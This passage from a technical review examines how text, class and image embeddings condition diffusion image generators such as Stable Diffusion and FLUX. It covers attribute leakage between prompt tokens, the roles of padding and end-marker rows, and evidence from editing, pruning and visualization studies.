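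Traces of the original photograph may have interfered with the new coat, as with the colour edits that failed in the same study. Ekin and Gandelsman's results show that text directions alone work reasonably well in FLUX when generation starts from pure noise.

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, in *FluxSpace*, a CVPR 2025 paper, edit FLUX where text and image have already combined, at the output of the attention layers. For each layer they compute three outputs from the same noisy image, using the original prompt ($a$), the edit prompt, such as "eyeglasses" ($a_e$), and an empty prompt ($a_\varnothing$). They remove from the second whatever it shares with the third and add the remainder at strength $\lambda$:

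$$\hat a=a+\lambda\Bigl(a_e-\frac{a_e\cdot a_\varnothing}{\lVert a_\varnothing\rVert^2}\,a_\varnothing\Bigr).$$

The output for the empty prompt represents what the layer would do with the image regardless of the prompt, so removing it should leave mainly the eyeglasses. A mask restricts the edit to positions that attend strongly to the edit prompt. For broad changes such as a comic style, the method edits the pooled CLIP vector instead, because that vector sets the scale and shift for the whole image.

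On 60 images, FluxSpace preserved the original better than four other methods, and 50 participants gave it 4.19 out of 5, against 3.34 for the next best. But it ranked third of the five at matching the edit description for eyeglasses and fourth for smiles. In Ekin and Gandelsman's later comparison, it again disturbed the image little but made weak edits. Some of its apparent precision may therefore come from changing less. To find out whether edits made after text and image combine are better isolated than edits to the text rows, researchers would have to compare the two at equal target change.

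## Where attributes become mixed together

When an edit to a woman's age also changes her sofa, the text encoder may have put information about the woman into the embedding row for "sofa". Alternatively, that row may contain nothing about her, and the denoiser may have learned from its training pictures that older women tend to own different sofas. A better text encoder would fix only the first problem.

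### One-way and two-way attention in the text encoder

In each layer of a text encoder, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. CLIP has a causal mask, which sets the weight on all later tokens to zero. T5 has no such restriction. For a prompt with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the row at position $p$ is therefore

$$\text{CLIP: } h_p=f(x_1,\dots,x_p),\qquad \text{T5: } h_p=f(x_1,\dots,x_N).$$

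In "a red car and a blue cup", CLIP's row for "cup" can contain information about "red", but its row for "car" cannot contain information about "blue", because "blue" comes later in the prompt. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a blue car, the blue must have come from a row after "car", which could be the end marker or padding, or from a mistake in the denoiser. With T5, the row for "car" may itself contain some information about "blue".

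Roy and colleagues measured this spread by swapping "cat" for "dog" and calculating how far the row at each position turned:

$$\theta_p=\arccos\bigl(\tilde h_p^{\text{cat}}\cdot\tilde h_p^{\text{dog}}\bigr),$$

where the tilde means that the row has been scaled to length one. They looked at the word "chair" in two prompts. In "a photo of a cat sitting on a chair", where the animal comes first, CLIP's row for "chair" turned considerably. In "a chair with a cat on it", it hardly moved. The causal mask guarantees the second result, since that row cannot depend on a word that follows it, so only the size of the turn in the first prompt is news. In T5 the order of the words mattered less. The end marker turned in both kinds of encoder.

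Roy and colleagues think backgrounds drift during edits because the rows that describe the scene also contain information about the subject. But the angle shows only that the vector moved, not that the denoiser draws a different chair.

Baumann and colleagues provide better evidence that the denoiser uses information a noun's embedding has picked up from other words. They used Prompt-to-Prompt to insert "old" into a prompt about a man, then reduced the weight of that word. The man's age varied a little around "old" but did not return smoothly to its original value. Their explanation is that the row for "man" already contained information about age, so weakening the adjective could not remove it.

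### How often words leak into each other

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested one word or fixed expression at a time. They encoded the whole prompt, kept the rows of that word or expression, and replaced all the others with rows from a prompt containing only padding. Then they generated an image and had a vision-language model check whether it showed anything else from the prompt. Information had leaked if something else did appear and was absent when they encoded the word or expression on its own.

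In FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, this happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 11%. The leaks ran forwards (835 times) and backwards (823 times) in the sentence almost equally often, as expected from T5's two-way attention. In "a green dog", the row for "dog" contained no visible green. The 11% is approximate because the rater's judgements of such leaks matched human ones only 81% of the time.

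So most words in T5 stay fairly separate, at least for visible objects. Information about relations between objects can spread to other tokens, which this test could not have detected. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* masked single tokens in a T5-based model that draws two shapes in a stated arrangement. Masking the words for the arrangement had little effect, but masking the second shape lowered accuracy for the shapes, their attributes and their arrangement by 50%. The arrangement must therefore have been available from rows other than those of the words that name it.

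Even a single word can be awkward to edit. T5 splits "pelican" into three pieces, and Kaplan and colleagues found that only the middle one, "lic", produces a pelican. In expressions of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the thing the expression names. Adding an edit direction to one of those tokens might have very little effect.

Some leaks change the meaning of a word entirely. In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", FLUX may draw baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which the intended meaning was clear to people but the image was wrong. In 93% of cases, the row for the ambiguous word already produced the wrong object when used alone, while the same word encoded without the rest of the sentence produced the right one. Replacing the faulty row with the clean one gave these results:

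| Model | Wrong meaning before | After restricting attention to boxes | After replacing the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |

This is strong causal evidence that the encoder is at fault. But the researchers deliberately collected prompts with ambiguous words, so the 93% applies only to mistaken word meanings, not to all mixing. These are the errors one would most expect the encoder to cause. Kaplan and colleagues report similar effects in Nano-Banana, a closed Google model.

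The same mechanism can carry a social bias. The prompt "A businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway. The embedding row for "runway" alone reproduced this difference, and replacing that row put the businesswoman at an airport.

### Colours on the wrong object

Prompts with two coloured objects are the standard test of whether each attribute stays with its own object. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) traced Stable Diffusion's failures on these prompts to CLIP. They encoded 60 objects with and without each of seven colours and compared the embedding rows. Some objects were much more strongly associated with certain colours than with others. Adding "black" changed the row for "sheep" very differently from adding "white", and "blue apple" stood out from apples of other colours. The end marker's row varied less than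 the noun's.

They then removed the colour from different rows and regenerated the image. For "black sheep", replacing the row for "sheep" with one from a prompt without "black" made the colour weaker. Replacing the end marker and padding instead gave a realistic sheep that was no longer black, even though the rows for "black" and "sheep" were unchanged. The unusual colour evidently reached the image mainly through the end marker and padding rows. However, the comparison is uneven, because the first swap replaced one row and the second replaced more than 70.

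Zhuang and colleagues suspect the padding of causing mix-ups between objects. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps of the two nouns did not overlap, but those of the padding tokens covered both. Attention maps alone cannot establish a cause. Their remedy leaves the padding alone in any case, and edits the nouns:

$$\hat h=h+\alpha v^{+}-\beta v^{-},\qquad \alpha=e^{0.6-\omega},\quad \beta=1-\omega^2 .$$

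For the apple in "a blue apple and a red chair", $v^+$ is the difference between the noun's row with and without "blue", averaged over five similar objects. The vector $v^-$ is the same difference for "red", the chair's colour. This applies the first view's subtraction in both directions. The strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on $\omega$, the cosine between the end marker and the last padding row of "blue apple". They rise from 0.74 and 0.19 when the two rows are close ($\omega=0.9$) to 1.11 and 0.75 when they are less similar ($\omega=0.5$).

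Annotators checked 2,400 images from 240 prompts:

| Method | Requested objects present | Objects with the right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.8% | 59.1% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 84.6% | 66.2% |
| Magnet | 68.6% | 74.0% |

Magnet cut the share of wrongly coloured objects from 41% to 26% by changing only the rows of the text embedding, but it did little for missing objects. Attend-and-Excite, which optimizes the image during denoising so that each object word gets attention, helped more with missing objects than with wrong colours. Wrong colours may therefore come more from the text embedding, and missing objects more from the denoiser, although one comparison is weak evidence.

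Hong, Choi and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Inference-Time CLIP Embedding Manipulation for Compositional Text-to-Image Alignment* (ICLR 2026), calling a missing object or attribute "concept loss" and a misplaced or blended one "concept confusion". They find that attention scores in CLIP's first layer already show how strongly each object is bound to its attribute, and they use those scores to correct confusion. They attribute loss to the encoder too. Concepts mentioned later in the prompt have embeddings with higher entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty.

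*STEDiff*, from June 2026, reports the opposite trend, with higher entropy for earlier tokens, and takes it to mean that early words dominate. The two papers may calculate entropy over different things. Until someone compares the calculations, entropy is a weak explanation for why later objects go missing.

A more direct argument comes from *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the same denoiser can draw coherent scenes of several objects when given better embeddings. CLIP's output must therefore be part of the problem. The denoiser may still be partly at fault, because an optimized embedding can also compensate for the denoiser's biases. If a denoiser tends to make apples red, an embedding that exaggerates blue will fix the picture without describing it more accurately.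 The same caveat applies to Magnet's edits.

### The end marker and the padding

Because of CLIP's causal mask, the end marker is the first token that can attend to the whole prompt, and CLIP's training loss applies directly to its vector. In *STEDiff*, an image generated from a single end-marker row looked much like the one from the full prompt. In *Padding Tone*, replacing every row except the end marker's gave a CLIP score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33 for the full table. In Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. An edit to the row for "man" therefore leaves an almost complete description of the unedited prompt in the end marker's row.

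Padding comes after the end marker, and CLIP does not mask it, so it can also take in the whole prompt. Researchers have disagreed about what it carries. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues removed rows from the table and regenerated the image. Removing one word rarely changed the overall content. Removing several words changed it far more than removing the same number of padding rows, and padding mattered less the further it was from the words. They concluded that the words hold the content and the padding holds the style. They could transfer a style by combining the word rows of one prompt with the padding rows of another.

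In *Prompt-Softbox-Prompt*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the masking on Stable Diffusion XL and reached a different conclusion. Padding affected only minor features such as the background and colours, while the end marker held the meaning of all the words and most of the style. Masking "turtleneck" removed the turtleneck from the picture only when the end marker was masked too. They also found that the start marker made no difference, whereas Yu, Luo and colleagues had found it indispensable in an older model.

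Both studies rely on sample images. *Padding Tone* is much larger, with six models, 500 prompts and 10 images per prompt. It replaces rows with "clean pads", which are taken from the encoder's output for a prompt of pure padding. The table therefore keeps its usual length, and every row is at least a normal encoder output. *Padding Tone* measures the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) between the new images and those from the full table. KID compares two sets of images using features extracted by a trained vision network, and a value near zero means the sets look alike.

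| Model | Text encoder | KID, words kept and padding replaced | KID, padding kept and words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted to the image model | 7.37 | 0.48 |

A frozen encoder is a ready-made one that the developers left unchanged while training the denoiser. In models with frozen encoders, replacing the padding made almost no difference, and padding alone produced images that had little to do with the prompt. The two encoders that were trained alongside the image model did put information into the padding. In LLaMA-UNet, which uses a language model as its encoder, the padding carried more information about the image than the words did. Most of that information was in the first fifth of the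 padding, which gave a CLIP score of 0.30 by itself, compared with 0.17 for the third fifth. Scaling down the encoder's adaptation made it use fewer padding tokens, which suggests that it had learned to use them during training.

KID compares whole sets of images, not pairs. If new padding changed the wallpaper in every picture but kept the overall mix of wallpapers the same, KID would stay near zero. The table is therefore consistent with the minor changes that Yang and colleagues saw.

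The end marker explains much of the remaining disagreement, because the studies put it in different groups:

| Study | Model | Where the end marker went | Conclusion about padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Luo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No group of its own, apparently with the padding | Holds the style |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Swapped together with the padding | Holds unusual colours, mixes objects |
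| Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Tested separately | Holds no meaning |
| *Padding Tone* | Stable Diffusion 2 and XL | Not with the padding | Unused |

*Padding Tone* cannot have counted the end marker as padding, because padding alone gave poor images and the end marker alone gave good ones. If Yu, Luo and colleagues counted it as padding, their style transfer included the end marker's summary of the whole second prompt, which would be enough to change the style.

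The models probably do differ. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, every padding token is another copy of the end marker, so padding probably carries some information. *STEDiff* and Magnet both find that these copies resemble the first one but drift away from it along the sequence. The drift is faster for unusual phrases like "blue apple" and for prompts with two people doing different things. *Padding Tone* did not test these older models, whose encoder was also frozen, so its rule that padding carries no information when the encoder is frozen may not apply to them.

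When editing, it is safest to assume that the padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 holds a fading copy of the whole prompt, and that in Stable Diffusion 2 and XL the end marker matters and the padding does not need to be edited.

### Padding as working storage

In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, padding rows carry almost no information when they leave the text encoder, but they gain it in the denoiser. Joint attention updates the text rows in every block, so the denoiser can add information to them. To test this, *Padding Tone* replaced rows before every attention block at every denoising step of FLUX, not just once at the input.

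| Rows that kept their contents | CLIP similarity to the full image | CLIP similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| First fifth of the padding | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |

An image generated from the padding alone was about halfway between an unrelated image and the one generated from the full prompt, although the padding started with almost no information about the prompt. Removing the padding's contents changed the image but did not make it match the prompt any less. When the prompt described a cosy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch, the raccoon came from the words, while the padding made the room cosy. *Padding Tone* compares such tokens to registers, the small stores in which a processor keeps intermediate results. The padding maps in *Seg4Diff* fit this description, since they covered whole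 objects even without a prompt.

The newest models have other tokens that can do the same job. Qwen-Image uses a language model as its text encoder and wraps each prompt in a chat format, which adds five tokens after the user's words. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that for short prompts these five tokens receive 76% of the image's attention to the text. Yet they contain very little information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. Replacing them with their average over 100 other prompts gave nearly the same image in most cases (median similarity 0.99), though a few images lost their object until the researchers increased guidance.

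To find out how the template tokens acquire their content, Li and colleagues blocked the tokens' attention, one denoiser block after another, while the model generated an apple. Blocking attention to the prompt had no effect, but blocking attention to the image made the apple disappear within two blocks. This suggests that information from the word "apple" enters the image in the first block, and that the template tokens copy it from the image in the second block and supply it to later ones.

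Their other experiment is less convincing. They copied attention heads from a run that generated a banana into a run that generated an apple, starting with the heads that attend least to the prompt. The apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the heads. But the heads that attend least to the prompt include some that only pass information between image positions, so they may have just copied the image of the banana.

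This kind of storage creates a third place where attributes can mix. In FLUX, editing the row for "woman" changes the image, the image changes the padding, and the padding then affects every part of the image. This mixing happens in text rows, but the encoder plays no part in it.

### Correlations the image model has learned

The woman on the sofa is the clearest case of mixing that CLIP's spreading of information between rows cannot explain. Baumann and colleagues added their age direction to the row for "woman" after the encoder had finished. Her sofa and the plants on her shelves also changed, even though the rows for "sofa", "flat", the end marker and the padding were the same as before.

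The change must have travelled through the denoiser, and it could have done so in several ways. Positions on the sofa may take some information directly from the row for "woman". Or the woman's face may change first and then influence the sofa through the attention between image positions. The direction itself may also share the blame. Its training used the denoiser's predictions for the whole picture, so it may have picked up some furniture along with the wrinkles. (Prompts that pair age with gender contaminate a direction in a similar way.)

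Leaving out the edit for the first ten of 50 steps reduces the problem without extra computation. The denoiser sets the layout early, using noise and the unedited prompt. When the edit begins, the noisy image $x_t$ already contains a sofa, and the denoiser has to produce an image consistent with it. It therefore completes a partly formed flat, given that the woman is old, instead of generating an old woman's flat from scratch.

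In Baumann and colleagues' comparison of methods, the delay more than halved the overall disturbance per unit of ageing, but it reduced the loss of identity by only a fifth and did not help stop the edit from affecting a second person. In images of a man and a woman, ageing one also aged the other a little, even with the delay, though setting a separate edit strength for each person could produce any combination of ages.

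So delaying the edit preserves whatever the early steps have fixed, which is mostly the layout. Correlations between faces, skin, hair and clothes can still affect the later steps. The delay also rules out edits that need a different layout. Combining the direction with Prompt-to-Prompt reduced the side effects further but doubled the computing time.

### When a changed sofa is an error

If an edit to a particular picture changes the owner's age and the sofa changes too, that is a fault. In a new picture, the sofa may reasonably depend on the owner's age, but only as strongly as it does in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of young women's flats in the training pictures have a floral sofa and 30% of old women's flats do. To match that difference, an edit from young to old needs to turn the sofa floral in 10% of pictures. If it does so in 60%, the model is exaggerating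 the association. Strong guidance makes this more likely because it magnifies every effect of the condition, including the effect on the sofa.

An edit can also produce the right overall share while changing many individual sofas. It might turn a quarter of the plain sofas floral and half of the floral ones plain, and still end up with 30%. The set of pictures would be realistic, but the edit would be useless to anyone who wanted to keep the same sofa.

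The prompt settles some cases. If it asks for a red leather sofa and the sofa turns floral when the woman ages, that is an error. If it mentions only "her flat", the model has to invent the furniture, and her age is reasonable evidence about what it looks like. It is also an error to draw the wrong sense of a word whose meaning is clear, as when Kaplan and colleagues asked for a standing zebra near a bus station and got a zebra crossing. The businesswoman's runway is harder to judge because both kinds of runway fit the prompt. But a model that always chooses between them by gender is relying on a stereotype, even if each picture is plausible.

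### An experiment to divide the blame

Kaplan and colleagues tested the encoder's part on word meanings, and Baumann and colleagues showed the denoiser's part on a sofa. Neither measured both on the same edit. In a model with cross-attention, that would take four steps:

1. Encode "a photo of a young woman on a sofa in her flat" and the same prompt with "old". The two tables have the same number of rows, and each row in one corresponds to a row in the other.
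2. Generate the young version, then three more images from the same noise. For these, take from the "old" table only the rows for the adjective and "woman", only the remaining rows, or all the rows.
3. Interpolate the swaps so that the woman ages equally with the subject's rows and with all the rows, and measure how much the sofa changes.
4. Repeat with rows from a prompt that means the same thing, to find out how much swapping alone disturbs the sofa.

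Replacing only the subject's rows leaves the row for "sofa" unchanged, so any change to the sofa comes through the denoiser. If replacing all the rows changes the sofa more for the same amount of ageing, the extra change comes from what the encoder spread to the other rows. Replacing only those other rows tests this directly, because the rows for "young woman" remain unedited. In FLUX, the experiment would also have to hold the other text rows at their unedited values before every block, as *Padding Tone* does, to separate the denoiser's use of padding from its direct effect on the image.

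The encoder's vector for "old" may contain a hint of old-fashioned furniture, learned from captions, and swapping rows cannot separate that from what the denoiser learned. Training small models from scratch can, using images like ELROND's coloured shapes. Large triangles would be mostly red in one set of training images, while size and colour would be independent in another. One could then train a denoiser on each set with each of two encoders, one that gives size and colour separate coordinates and one that mixes them.

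| | Size and colour independent in the images | Large triangles mostly red |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | No mixing expected | Mixing from the denoiser |
| Mixed coordinates | Mixing from the encoder | Mixing from both |

The test is to enlarge a triangle by editing its embedding and measure how much redder it becomes, both with prompts that state its colour and with prompts that don't. If the triangle reddens more when the encoder and the denoiser both mix size with colour than the sum of what each causes alone, then each increases the other's effect, and repairing either one would remove more mixing than it causes alone.

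## Whether the findings hold for class, pose and image embeddings

Nearly all the evidence comes from text embeddings, which have a row for each piece of the prompt, so a user can edit just the row for "woman". A class label, a pose or a photograph often reaches the denoiser as a single vector. With a single vector, attributes can't leak between rows, but a user also can't select the woman's row, so every edit changes the condition for the whole picture. Good results with text therefore don't guarantee that edits to these vectors will be meaningful.

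### Nearly identical class vectors

Pham and colleagues compared the condition vectors of different classes in six diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The condition vector, which enters through adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN), is the sum $c=y+t$ of a class vector $y$ and a step vector $t$. The average cosine between the condition vectors of two classes was 0.90 in the oldest model, DiT, and 0.98 to 0.99 in the other five. The average cosine between condition vectors was above 0.999 in X-MDPT, which draws a person in a given pose, and in MDSGen, which generates sound for a video.

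An appendix repeats the measurement on $y$ alone:

| Model | Condition | Cosine with step vector | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | class | 0.900 | 0.777 |
| SiT | class | 0.985 | 0.544 |
| MDT | class | 0.991 | 0.854 |
| LightningDiT | class | 0.978 | 0.717 |
| MG | class | 0.993 | 0.685 |
| REPA | class | 0.995 | 0.519 |
| U-ViT (no AdaLN) | class | 0.979 | 0.002 |
| X-MDPT | pose | 0.9998 | 0.986 |
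| MDSGen | video | 0.9999 | 0.992 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | text | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Much of the similarity between class embeddings comes from the timestep vector $t$. At any given step, the same $t$ is added to every class vector, and when $t$ is long, the sums point in similar directions. In U-ViT, which takes in the condition by concatenation, the class vectors have almost nothing in common without the timestep vector. The pose, video and text vectors stay nearly parallel without it, so most of what they share must be in the condition itself. The networks that compute these vectors may add a similar component to every output, but the measurements don't establish the cause.

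### Why a high cosine need not mean lost information

Suppose two condition vectors share a part $s$ of length 10 and also have class parts $a$ and $b$ of length 1, with all three perpendicular to one another. Then

$$\cos(s+a,\,s+b)=\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s+a\rVert\,\lVert s+b\rVert}=\frac{100}{101}\approx0.99 .$$

The class parts are completely unrelated, so subtracting the shared part $s$ reduces the cosine to 0. If $s$ is $L$ times as long as each class part, the cosine before subtraction is $L^2/(L^2+1)$, which reaches 0.9999 when $s$ is only 100 times as long.

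The denoiser can still distinguish the classes. Pham and colleagues write the AdaLN scale as a linear function, $\gamma(c)=W_\gamma c$, in which case the scales for two classes with embeddings $a$ and $b$ differ by $W_\gamma(a-b)$, and the part the embeddings share cancels. Large weights in $W_\gamma$ can turn a small difference between embeddings into a large difference in scale. The models generate images of the right classes, so the embeddings must contain the information that distinguishes them.

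The shared part matters more when choosing an edit strength. In the example, an edit one tenth as long as the whole vector is as long as the class part, so it could turn one class into another. Setting strengths relative to the differences between classes is therefore safer. Moving along a sphere, as in the third view, would make little difference here because the two vectors are only about 8 degrees apart.

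Pham and colleagues warn that such compact vectors may merge unrelated meanings and limit fine-grained editing. That is possible, but the high cosine similarities between class embeddings are not evidence for it, because adding the same long vector to every embedding would raise the similarities without merging their meanings.

### The participation ratio

Their second measure estimates how many of a vector's numbers account for most of its size. For a vector with $d$ numbers $c_i$, the participation ratio is

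$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lvert c_i\rvert\bigr)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2},$$

and dividing by $d$ gives the normalized version. For $(1,1,1,1)$ the ratio is $16/4=4$, since all four numbers contribute equally. For $(10,1,1,1)$ it is $169/103\approx1.6$, or 41% of the maximum.

Five of the six ImageNet models had ratios between 18 and 26, or about 2% of the 1,152 numbers in their embeddings. The sixth, DiT, had a ratio of 121 (10%). The ratio was 14% of the embedding's length in MDSGen and 48% in X-MDPT. The concentration develops during training. In a smaller version of REPA, the ratio fell from about 90% of the embedding's length to below 6% over 200,000 training steps.

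Pham and colleagues conclude that a few large numbers, which they call the head, hold most of the meaning. But the ratio measures only size, so the 10 in the example dominates the ratio even if it is the same for every class and therefore carries no information about class. Leaving out the step vector raised the normalized ratio for the six models to between 36% and 70%, so most of the concentration came from the step number.

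The variances are better evidence. Between 15 and 20 numbers in the embedding account for most of the variation between classes, so class differences are unevenly spread. The variances don't measure how strongly the denoiser responds to those differences, which pruning tests directly.

### What the pruning results show

Pruning means setting some of the numbers in $c$ to zero before passing it to the denoiser. The table gives the results for REPA, with 5,000 images per row. FID here compares the images with real photographs, and the Inception Score rises when a classifier confidently recognizes a wide variety of objects.

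| Numbers set to zero | Steps | FID | Inception Score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.17 | 176.0 | 29.7 |
| 448 smallest (39%) | first only | 7.17 | 176.0 | 29.8 |
| 448 smallest (39%) | last few | 7.16 | 175.5 | 29.8 |
| 448 smallest (39%) | all | 7.21 | 172.0 | 29.7 |
| 762 smallest (66%) | all | 9.22 | 125.2 | 29.2 |
| 1,110 smallest (96%) | all | 56.23 | 20.5 | 22.2 |
| 2 largest | all | 7.85 | 164.2 | 29.6 |
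| 8 largest | all | 523.76 | 2.0 | 22.7 |

Removing 39% of the numbers makes very little difference. The paper also reports that pruning can improve images, but for REPA the best improvement in FID is 0.01, too small to mean much. According to the abstract, quality is largely unaffected even when two thirds of the numbers are removed. That is roughly true of the CLIP score, but the Inception Score falls by 29% and FID rises by 2.

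The results for the largest numbers fit less well with the idea that they hold the meaning. Removing the two largest does less damage than removing the 762 smallest. Removing the eight largest destroys the images. The Inception Score is then 2, close to the minimum of 1, which means that the classifier recognized almost nothing. A denoiser that had lost only the class should still produce realistic images of something, so the eight numbers evidently include information that it needs for every image, most likely the step number.

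Two studies of the largest activations inside diffusion transformers fit this explanation. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 3 they occur at activation number 810 in every image position. Their size depended on the denoising step, and the text had a negligible effect. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* reports that they hardly changed across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise decreased. The parallel is only suggestive, because these activations are in the denoiser, not the condition vector.

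In REPA, at least, the few largest numbers in the embedding are not enough to specify a class. Removing 1,110 numbers left the 42 largest in place, but the CLIP score was as low as for the ruined images. With 762 removed, the score was 29.2, and most of the drop came after that. The denoiser must therefore rely heavily on the 348 numbers removed between those two points to draw the right class, even though their absolute values are only between 0.02 and 0.05.

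Setting a number to zero removes both its class information and its step information. A cleaner test would replace it with its average over all classes at that step, which removes only what distinguishes the classes. Another option is to prune a model that has no step vector, which would affect only the condition. Chávez (2026), in *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers without step vectors on two small image collections, and some matched or beat the usual versions.

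For pose, Pham and colleagues removed 40% of the numbers in X-MDPT's conditioning embedding. FID rose from 18.64 to 18.67 and LPIPS from 0.1672 to 0.1675, so the removed numbers were nearly redundant.

None of these tests identifies which visual feature a number controls. Pruning can show that a number matters, but not whether it affects fur, background or lighting, and an attribute may depend on a combination of many numbers. Finding out would require comparing paired images at increasing edit strengths, as for text. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev et al., 2026) gives some reason for optimism about such edits. It studied the pooled text vector, which enters the model through the same kind of mechanism. The vector contributed little in ordinary use, but using it as guidance could shift images towards desired properties without any training.

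### Which features define a class

A tench is a freshwater fish, and photographs of one often include the angler who caught it. A model that learns the label "tench" from such photographs may therefore learn to draw anglers too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, try to separate the features that define a class from those that merely accompany it. Their method, CLARID, keeps the class label fixed and edits the noisy image:

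1. Start from a photograph of the class and run the model backwards to get a noisy version, $x_t$.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the denoiser's internal features with respect to $x_t$, and find the $k$ directions in $x_t$ that change those features most.
3. Remove those directions. If $V_k$ is the matrix with the directions as columns, the new noisy image is

$$\tilde x_t=(I-V_kV_k^{\top})\,x_t .$$

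4. Denoise $\tilde x_t$ with the same class label.

The reasoning is that, with the label fixed, a direction with a large effect probably changes something the label does not determine. The step has to be noisy enough for the picture to change but not so noisy that the label loses its influence. To find this step, the researchers generate images in which they start using the label at different steps, and look for the point where a classifier's accuracy levels off. They choose the number of directions, $k$, separately for each photograph, stopping where further directions have much less effect.

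In the paper's examples, the fish remains and the angler disappears. After the removal, the denoiser's features for 1,000 images from 20 classes also formed clusters that matched the classes better. A more independent test used the edited images and their features to help train an image classifier. On test photographs with random backgrounds, the classifier was 83.6% accurate, compared with 81.1% for ordinary training. The same training with images from classifier-free guidance reached 82.6%, so the advantage specific to CLARID was one percentage point.

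The method assumes that large changes are irrelevant to the class. But some features of the fish itself, such as its pose, may have a large effect, and a riverbank that appears in nearly every photograph may have a small effect and so remain. Xu and colleagues also report that a poor choice of step or number of directions can cause artefacts. Because CLARID never changes the class vector, it cannot show which part of that vector produces the fish.

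### Many images from one embedding

When a diffusion model is conditioned on an image embedding, researchers can compare the generated images with the original photograph. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) built a diffusion model called RCDM for this purpose in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. An image network turns a photograph $x$ into a vector $h=f(x)$, and RCDM learns to generate images from $h$. To study one photograph, they keep $h$ fixed and generate several images from different noise. The vector $h$ probably encodes the features that all these images share, and probably doesn't encode those that vary.

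They applied this to networks that learn from unlabelled photographs. Such a network learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of a photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones. It has a main part, the backbone, followed by a small projector that most users discard after training. Many researchers believed the training made the backbone insensitive to the alterations.

Images generated from backbone vectors kept the animal's pose and size, and reflected whether the original was in colour and what colours its background had. Only vertical shifts seemed to disappear. Images generated from projector vectors varied much more. This agrees with a separate test in which a simple classifier was about ten percentage points more accurate with backbone vectors than with projector vectors.

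The method works only if the diffusion model makes proper use of $h$. To check this, Bordes and colleagues passed each generated image back through the image network and ranked 50,000 real photographs by how close their vectors were to the generated image's vector. For four networks trained without labels, the original photograph had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16, where 1 is perfect. For a network trained with labels, the average was 5.65, so conclusions about that network are less secure.

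A feature shared by all the images is weaker evidence about $h$ when it is common in the training data. If half of all dogs in the training data face left, seven independent images have a 1 in 64 chance ($2\times0.5^7$) of all showing the same direction, so seven matching images would be good evidence that $h$ encodes direction. But if 90% of the photographs have grass in them, seven images will all have grass about 48% of the time even when $h$ contains nothing about it. The comparison should therefore include images generated from other embeddings, to show how often the feature appears anyway. Grass might also appear in every image because $h$ encodes a cow and the model has learned that cows stand on grass.

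Bordes and colleagues also edited the embeddings. For a photograph of a dog in clothes, they found the numbers in $h$ that were most often active in similar photographs, nearly all of which showed dogs without clothes. Setting these numbers to zero produced pictures of clothes without a dog. Replacing them with the values from another dog's photograph produced pictures of that dog wearing clothes. So even a single vector can keep an object and its surroundings partly separate, at least near the embeddings of some photographs.

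Researchers still use the approach. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) applies the same rule to an image search system. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) trains such models on images of churches and faces.

### Sparse features of CLIP image embeddings

Some image generators take CLIP's vector for a picture as their condition. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.4 million of these 1,280-dimensional vectors and used the generator Kandinsky 2.2 to turn edited vectors into images. The autoencoder had 163,840 features, but only about 58,000 ever became active. Some of these represented golden retrievers, and others represented a time of day or the presence of two of something.

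The dictionary reproduced 88% of the variation in the vectors, and the part it missed included some of what made the images attractive. Daujotas therefore added the reconstruction error back after each edit. This gives the original vector plus the edit direction $W_{\text{dec}}\Delta z$ from the second view, so reconstruction quality no longer affects the edit.

Daujotas turned up each feature on one standard image to see what it adds to a picture, not only what it detects, and called the result the feature's icon. A human rater judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 icons clearly showed the feature's effect. The language model Gemini wrote a label for each feature, and the rater judged 63% of another 200 labels to be good or great.

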